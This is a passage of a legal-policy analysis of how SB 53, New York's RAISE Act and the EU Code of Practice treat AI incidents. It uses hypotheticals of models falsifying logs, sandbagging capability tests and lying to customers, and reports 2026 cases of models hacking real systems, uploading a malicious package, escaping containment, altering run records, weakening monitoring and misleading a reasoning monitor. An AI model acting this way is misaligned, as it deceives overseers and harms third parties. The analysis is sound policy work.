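The model has deceived its developer about something the log exists to record, and no evaluation was under way. If replays show that it falsifies entries mainly when a true entry would set off an alert, Alder will struggle to call this a mistake. Whether to report it then depends on the risk. Alder can reasonably decide not to report if the folder contained old test images and the model has no dangerous skills. If the folder contained passwords for the system that trains Alder's next model, and the model is good at hacking,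 Alder should report.

The fact that Alder's network monitor caught this change is weak evidence that the risk hasn't increased, unless Alder knows what share of such changes the monitor catches. Under the Code, Alder would probably have to treat the episode as a near miss or a change in propensity, and check whether its Model Report still holds.

### The same behaviour in a test built to provoke it

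Now suppose the model does the same thing in a simulated server room that Alder built to test whether it would falsify a log. SB 53 doesn't require a report, even if the model falsifies the log in 60% of trials. The Code would require Alder to include the result in its Model Report if it is relevant to a systemic risk.

The test could also affect whether Alder must report a later incident under SB 53. If the model falsifies a real log a month later, Alder might argue that the incident demonstrates no increase in risk, because it already knew about the behaviour from the test. A court should be reluctant to accept this, since a developer could then avoid reporting real deception by provoking it in a test first. One answer would be to compare the risk with what Alder had last told the state rather than what it privately knew. Another is that the real incident showed the behaviour happens outside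 tests, which Alder could not have been sure of before.

### A model sandbags a biology test

In the third case, Alder tests whether its model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and the model deliberately answers badly. On a literal reading, the exception doesn't apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception, and this test is designed to measure biological skill.

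Alder's lawyers would probably focus on the word "monitoring". A one-off test isn't monitoring in the everyday sense, and SB 53's findings distinguish monitoring from assessment in the statement that incident reports help the government "monitor, assess, and respond". The better argument for reporting is that Alder's framework applies extra safeguards to models that cross a capability threshold, so a falsely low score could keep those safeguards switched off.

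If Alder can show that the model sandbagged, the risk condition is easier to meet than in the other cases, because SB 53 lists expert help with a biological weapon as one way a model could cause a catastrophe. But sandbagging is hard to prove. A low score might mean that the model doesn't know the answers, or that its safety training makes it refuse to give them, which isn't deceptive if it refuses openly. The evidence would be more convincing if the model scored 75% in general but 30% when it had learned that a high score would lead to restrictions.

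A model hiding an ability from its developer may be the most valuable case for a state to hear about, since the hidden ability can undermine every later decision about the model. A developer could also easily leave it unreported by concluding that the evidence was ambiguous or that tests don't count as monitoring.

### A model lies to a customer

In the last case, a hospital uses Alder's model to manage its backups. The model tells the hospital's technicians that last night's backup succeeded, even though it has processed an error message showing that the backup failed.

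The clause doesn't cover this, because the model deceived a customer rather than the developer. It also wouldn't cover a model that misled power grid operators about a safety system, even though the risk might be much greater than in Alder's server room. Alder would have to file a report only if the lie led to harm that fits another category, or if the model was also trying to evade Alder's own monitoring of customer sessions.

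The distinction is defensible, because a developer that can't trust its own records can't correct the model. But it excludes useful evidence. The July 2025 analysis describes a test in which GPT-4 told a human worker that it had impaired vision, to get help with a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website. The analysis gives this as an example of a model evading human oversight, although the worker wasn't employed by the developer. The Code's definition is broader, covering behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs "in others", which includes customers.

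### Whether the exception discards the best evidence

Tests that provoke deception are more informative than chance discoveries. If Alder runs 20,000 trials and the model falsifies the log in 600, the company knows that the rate in that setting is about 3%. If its staff find one false entry in six months of ordinary work, they can't tell whether it was the only one. Staff are also least likely to notice the most skilful deception by chance, so reports from routine work will tend to describe clumsy models.

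The evidence that persuaded legislators came mainly from experiments. Besides GPT-4's lie and the chess and blackmail experiments, the July analysis cites a model due for replacement that copied its code to the computer meant for its successor. According to the analysis, these behaviours "were observed in research settings" but still raise substantial concerns. If a developer saw a model deceive its staff in a comparable way during a test designed to provoke deception, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state.

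Defenders of the exception can answer that requiring a report of each provoked result would penalize companies for testing. Alder would have to file 600 reports, or one report covering all 600 results, while a company that never ran the test would file none. If each unreported result were a separate violation, Alder's maximum penalty would be $600 million. Researchers also sometimes train a model to deceive in order to study how to detect deception, and it would be absurd to treat every lie from such a model as an emergency.

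Provoked results can also mislead, because a model may behave better or worse than usual when a task looks like a test. A false entry in a real log shows what the model did in real work. The exception therefore leaves the most realistic evidence in place, though it removes the results that are easiest to count.

What a state loses depends on how it plans to use the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for incident information that include preventing repeats of past harms, finding new risks, evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurers. Provoked results are very useful for finding new risks and evaluating safeguards, but less useful to insurers, who need to know how often something goes wrong in ordinary use.

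The objection that reporting punishes testing is persuasive against reporting every result as an incident, but not against reporting a total. A developer could tell the state, once per model, how many trials it ran to test whether the model would deceive its staff, and how often the model did. SB 53's transparency reports and confidential summaries of internal-use risk could include these figures, but both need only be summaries, so a developer can leave out the 3%. Requiring the figures would preserve most of the evidence without treating test results as incidents.

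### Whether a duty to report discourages looking

In California, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never discovers an incident does not miss the deadline. The synopsis of the September 2025 committee analysis says the deadline runs from the incident itself, but both the final statute and the analysis's detailed account of the bill refer to discovery.

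Suppose that Alder's model and a model made by its rival Birch each deceive their developer 20 times a year in ways the clause covers. Alder's monitor catches 90% of cases, so the company files about 18 reports. Birch reads a random 1% of its sessions and has an 82% chance of finding no cases (0.99^20). To the state, Alder's model looks like the dangerous one. Alder also has a deadline for each report and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each deadline it misses.

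The incentive is probably modest. SB 53 penalises companies for failing to report an incident, not for having one, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. Companies also have a strong reason of their own to find agents that falsify their records. A company may worry more about the consequences of a discovery, such as a delayed release or awkward questions from the state. The Code includes a reassurance that a report of a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", but SB 53 contains no such statement.

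A large developer can't ignore the subject entirely, because its framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow that framework. But if Birch promises to read 1% of sessions and does so, it has complied. The Code is somewhat stricter, because it requires signatories to monitor their models after release and to track relevant information before a serious incident occurs. The post-market monitoring duty starts only when a model goes on the market, though, so it doesn't cover a model that a company has so far used only internally.

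New York's wording makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by putting off a conclusion. The reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose a monitor flags a falsified log on Monday, an engineer confirms it on Tuesday, and a committee spends six weeks deciding whether it counts as deception. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee finished. In New York, the reporting period probably started on Tuesday, as long as the engineer's findings also pointed to a material increase in risk.

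Even New York's rule applies only once the developer learns the facts. If an automated monitor raises an alert that no employee opens, it is unclear whether the company has learned anything. Courts in other areas of law sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and they might do so here if a company had switched off its alerts to avoid reporting. They would find that harder to do with a company like Birch that never built a good monitor.

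States could reduce the problem by asking developers how thoroughly they looked for incidents. If Alder and Birch had to state how many sessions they examined and what share of planted test cases their monitors caught, an official could see that Birch's empty record was very weak evidence that no incidents had occurred. New York's office could probably require these disclosures through its power over reporting. In California, the legislature would have to amend the statute, or companies would have to commit to the disclosures voluntarily in their frameworks.

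## Other reportable incidents, tested on cases from 2026

Apart from a model deceiving its developer, almost every incident that the three instruments make reportable involves harm that has already happened. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests. These events are a useful check on the reporting rules because the models misbehaved on real systems but caused nothing close to mass casualties.

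### Triggers and deadlines

| Instrument | Trigger | Is actual harm needed? | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of weights | Only the breach itself | 5 days |
| The Code | Death | Yes | 10 days |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | Yes, or an infringement | 15 days |
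| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Loss of control | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Deceiving the developer | No, but it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| Amended RAISE Act | The same four as SB 53 | Same | 72 hours |
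| 2025 New York bill (repealed) | Known critical harm | Yes | 72 hours |
| 2025 New York bill (repealed) | Autonomous behaviour, escape or theft of weights, failure of controls, or unauthorised use | No, but it must provide evidence of increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |

Both state laws also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

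### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

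Article 55 requires developers to report such incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. Commitment 9 of the Code, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets the deadlines in the table. They run from when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A signatory must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the outcome.

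The five-day category is the most relevant to misbehaving models, because it covers cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights. But its legal basis is doubtful. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any other interpretation. A signatory could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the Act's four outcomes, and that the five-day category just sets the deadline for reporting it.

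Measure 9.3 is better read as covering a serious breach even when no further harm follows. It applies when a model's involvement "led to" a serious breach. A copy of a model's weights would rarely hurt anyone within five days, so if further harm were required, that part of the measure would almost never apply.

The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) doesn't resolve the question, because it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered. The Commission did publish a standard reporting template for systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

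The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved and must include a root cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them. The AI Office could learn more about a model's propensities from that analysis than from the first report.

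### The state triggers that require harm

If someone steals a copy of a frontier model's weights, SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law's whistleblower rules use a wider definition, under which property damage is enough, but that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects.

The loss-of-control trigger has the same limit, because it applies only when someone is physically hurt. A developer might have to report an agent that escaped its operators and broke one person's finger, but the trigger would not cover an escaped agent that only wiped the databases of 1,000 companies.

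The remaining trigger, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", does cover property. The thresholds for catastrophic risk are more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the trigger most naturally requires harm on that scale. The Attorney General could argue that any harm counts if the incident could plausibly have become a catastrophe. But the clause refers to the risk materialising, and legislators deliberately narrowed the incident categories to cases of actual harm. On the natural reading, California would usually learn of such an event from the news before it received the developer's report.

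The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it adds less than it seems to. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced plans to attack a hospital with them, the danger might be imminent, but the theft wouldn't meet the definition until someone was hurt. In practice, the rule covers some cases of deception, and cases where people have already been hurt and others are still in danger.

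New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, copies California's four triggers. The main change is the deadline, which *Section 1422* (2026) sets at 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. The difference wouldn't have mattered for most events in 2026, because they fell outside all four triggers and so had no deadline.

### What New York removed

The 2025 New York bill would have required reports of several kinds of event even if they hurt nobody. One was autonomous behaviour that no user requested, which was in the first draft and remained in the text that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. The New York State Senate's version listed three others: the theft, release or escape of a model's weights; the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls"; and unauthorised use of a model. Any of these events would have been reportable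 only if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which would have excluded most odd behaviour.

The final law contains none of these triggers. According to MultiState, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and the compromise kept some of New York's provisions. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which is faster than California's, and its "reasonable belief" standard, but it adopted California's list of incidents, so the deadline now applies to far fewer events.

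The 2025 text provided that it would take effect 90 days after becoming law, about 19 March 2026. Hochul signed its replacement on 27 March. Even if the old triggers applied during that week, none of the events below came to light then.

### Four intrusions during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

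In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions wrongly told it that it had no internet access, and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. According to Anthropic, the four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third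 parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

Probably none of the four incidents was reportable under **SB 53**. Nobody accessed the models' weights without permission, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests bodily injury or damage close to $1 billion. The attacks may qualify as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, one of the law's grounds for catastrophic risk, but that ground still requires mass harm.

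The deception clause comes closest to applying to Mythos 5. The tests were designed to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic's experiments cast doubt on that statement. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to treat them as evidence of a real system. In later questioning, the model was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

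Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A false claim that gets past a monitor resembles a deceptive technique, but the model may have misread the evidence in a convenient direction. The clause applies only if the model uses deception to subvert controls or monitoring, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight or conceal evidence. The people who installed the malicious package were more obviously deceived, but the clause covers only deception of the model's developer.

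The answer might be different if experiments showed that Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation mainly when the claim would stop a monitor from intervening. Anthropic's evidence from the model's internal activity only "weakly suggested" that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

**The Code.** Anthropic has signed the Code, and the incidents involving Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 probably count as serious cybersecurity breaches. If the data Opus 4.7 took included personal information about people in the EU, the incident might also have infringed data protection obligations. The other two incidents are harder to classify without knowing what the models did inside the accounts and systems they entered.

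Anthropic knew about its models' involvement in the first three incidents by 30 July, so any initial report on them was due by 4 August, two days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. For the fourth incident, the deadline ran from when Anthropic discovered it in August, not from the attack in January, so a report seven months after the attack could still have been on time.

Anthropic could object that the incidents happened before release. Article 2(8) of the AI Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A test that reaches the real internet by accident doesn't clearly fall under either the exclusion or its exception. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", so a signatory would have difficulty relying on the exclusion. The objection would be stronger for the internal research model if Anthropic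 never placed it on the market.

**New York.** If the amended RAISE Act had been in force, the result would have been the same as in California. The 2025 bill might well have required a report. Anthropic could have argued that the models were acting at the testers' request, since the testers had asked for an attack without limiting its scope. The trigger for failed controls would have been harder to dispute, because the missing barrier between the test and the internet was a technical control that failed completely.

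The main dispute would have been over increased risk of critical harm. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A regulator could cite the 80% figure as evidence that the original incident reflected a propensity. But few cyberattacks cause $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic could argue that nothing in the tests approached that scale.

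### OpenAI's escaped agents

On 21 July, nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI disclosed the escape in which hundreds of its agents compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. This was a clearer loss of control than Anthropic's incidents, because the agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them. But it wouldn't meet SB 53's loss-of-control trigger unless someone was injured. Because it was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI probably had to report it to the AI Office within five days of tracing the intrusion to its own agents.

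OpenAI reported that agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. This is a better candidate for SB 53's deception clause, because falsifying a record that the developer uses for supervision is close to the clause's central case. An attempt may count even if it fails. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the remaining question is whether it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. That depends on what the agents could have done unobserved, which OpenAI is in the best position to know.

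A developer may therefore have to report an edited log that harmed no one to California, but not the break-in at Hugging Face. This makes some sense if the deception clause is meant to warn the state that a developer's records may be unreliable, but less sense if it is meant to reflect how dangerous the two events were.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam.

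SB 53 may not have applied. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, and if Haiku 4.5 was trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, it wasn't a frontier model under the law. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. Even if Haiku 4.5 was above the threshold, Anthropic probably didn't have to report the incident, because the tip injured nobody and deceived, at most, the police.

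The Code's triggers don't cover this case either. A tip that goes straight to a spam folder causes no serious harm. The AI Act covers indirect harm, so a false accusation could count if detectives acted on it, for example by arresting an innocent person. For a systemic-risk model, the unread tip would be a near miss at most, and a weak one, since police receive many false tips and have ways of checking them.

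The condition in the 2025 New York bill would probably have excluded the case unless an investigation showed that the same tendency also affected much more dangerous tasks. A model that contacts the police without being asked is acting autonomously, but one false tip is poor evidence of an increased risk of 100 casualties.

Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported. Shorter reporting deadlines wouldn't prevent slow detection, because they start only when the developer learns of the incident.

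### Intrusions by Meta's and Google's models

In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

SB 53 treats these cases much like Anthropic's. An intrusion is reportable only if it causes physical injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model also deceived its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The amended RAISE Act would give the same result.

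Google and Meta could have different duties in the EU after identical incidents, because Google signed the Code and Meta refused. Suppose each company's model copied a confidential list of industrial suppliers and damaged nothing. Google would probably have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it could argue that the theft caused none of the four outcomes in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. That argument would be weaker if the list contained personal data about people in the EU, because the intrusion might have infringed obligations that protect their fundamental rights.

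Meta would also have no fixed deadline for reporting. The Commission could use the Code's five-day deadline as a guide to interpreting "without undue delay", but Meta could reply that it never agreed to that deadline.

### Whether anyone filed a report

Outsiders can't reliably find out whether the companies reported these events to California or the AI Office. Developers and members of the public submit reports to California confidentially, through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and SB 53 exempts developers' reports from public records requests. The Code doesn't require signatories to publish their incident reports. The lack of a published report is therefore very weak evidence that a company didn't report an event.

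If developers read the triggers as narrowly as the text allows, the first annual report from California's Office of Emergency Services could list few or no incidents, even though models from four companies broke into outside systems during the year it covers. The office could avoid misleading readers by explaining how narrow the definition is.

An organisation attacked by a model can use the same portal, since SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's, and a victim's report doesn't change whether an intrusion counts as a critical safety incident.

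The public knows about these intrusions largely because the companies disclosed or confirmed them. Anthropic encouraged other labs to review their own tests and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.

One weakness of voluntary disclosure is that a company's first explanation may be wrong about a model's propensities. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the incidents also reflected biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models claimed to believe.

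A regulator that received only the July account would have learned about a misconfigured network but not the propensities. Under the Code, a signatory has to update its report and eventually explain the root cause. Under both state laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report", so it can leave the first explanation uncorrected unless that explanation is a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

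### Whether to require reports of near misses

Reports of near misses are useful because serious accidents are rare. Suppose each escape of a certain kind has a 1 in 200 chance of doing catastrophic damage, and 100 occur across the industry in a year. The chance that none is catastrophic is 61% (0.995^100). A regulator that receives reports only of catastrophes would then receive none, even though companies had 100 warnings.

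The Code requires some of this information. A near miss can require an update to a Model Report, and a serious incident report must eventually include patterns that may be connected to the incident, such as "individual or aggregate data on near misses". The second provision applies only after a serious incident, so the data can help explain that incident but comes too late to help prevent it.

The main objection is that there would be too many false alarms. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, or 2.3 million for each of the four incidents. At a minute per transcript, officials would need about 85 years of full-time work to review one company's search.

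This comparison exaggerates the problem, because no sensible law would require a report for every transcript that contains a web address. A narrower trigger would produce far fewer reports. If 15 companies each reported 20 near misses a month and an official spent two hours on each, reviewing them would take about four full-time staff. The harder task is to write a trigger that is narrow but not so vague that companies can decide nothing qualifies.

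The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, offers one possible wording. It would give companies seven days to report certain incidents to the Department of Commerce, including, according to PYMNTS, attempts by models to evade human oversight. A June draft of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also covers harm that was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but was prevented "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards, controls, or mitigations of the developer". The draft's examples of such circumstances are the conduct of a third party, a user's lack of capability or intent, and "other fortuity".

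Under this clause, a developer must report an attack that failed only by luck, for example because the target happened to be offline, if the likely harm was serious enough. The clause does not require a report when the developer's monitor blocked the attack as intended.

The distinction is harder to draw for Anthropic's internal research model, which stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued attacking in most cases, so the company concluded that stopping may have been a "lucky outcome". A developer would need to run that experiment to know whether a safeguard, in this case the model's training, had worked. Few will do so within seven days, so the law would need to allow a provisional report and require a later correction.

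The Moran bill could also affect the state rules. California and New York may each let developers comply with a federal reporting law instead of the state's if the federal standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. The bill's seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, but New York's office might reasonably conclude that it isn't equivalent to New York's 72 hours. New York would also require developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

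Another option is to keep reporting voluntary. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for reporting AI failures, security breaches and other potentially hazardous incidents. It asked whether a lab that discovered a dangerous capability would tell the world, notify the government confidentially, or "quietly patch it up before release". The disclosures of 2026 suggest that some companies will publicly disclose incidents, at least intrusions that the victims might discover anyway. They are weaker evidence that companies would disclose near misses that only the developer could know about.

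A mandatory reporting rule for a small class of events therefore seems justified. Developers could file an individual report whenever a model, without authorisation, enters a real outside system or escapes its test environment, and whenever only luck prevented serious harm. They could report everything else in quarterly totals, along with the number of sessions they examined. Under that rule, Anthropic would have filed four individual reports and counted the tip to the Philadelphia police in a quarterly total.

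New York could probably adopt much of this without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets its office consider additional reporting requirements. A developer might object that legislators deliberately removed the 2025 bill's broader triggers and that the office can't restore them by rule. The office would have a stronger legal case if it asked developers to include totals in their existing summaries of internal-use risk, although those summaries wouldn't cover every test run by an outside partner.
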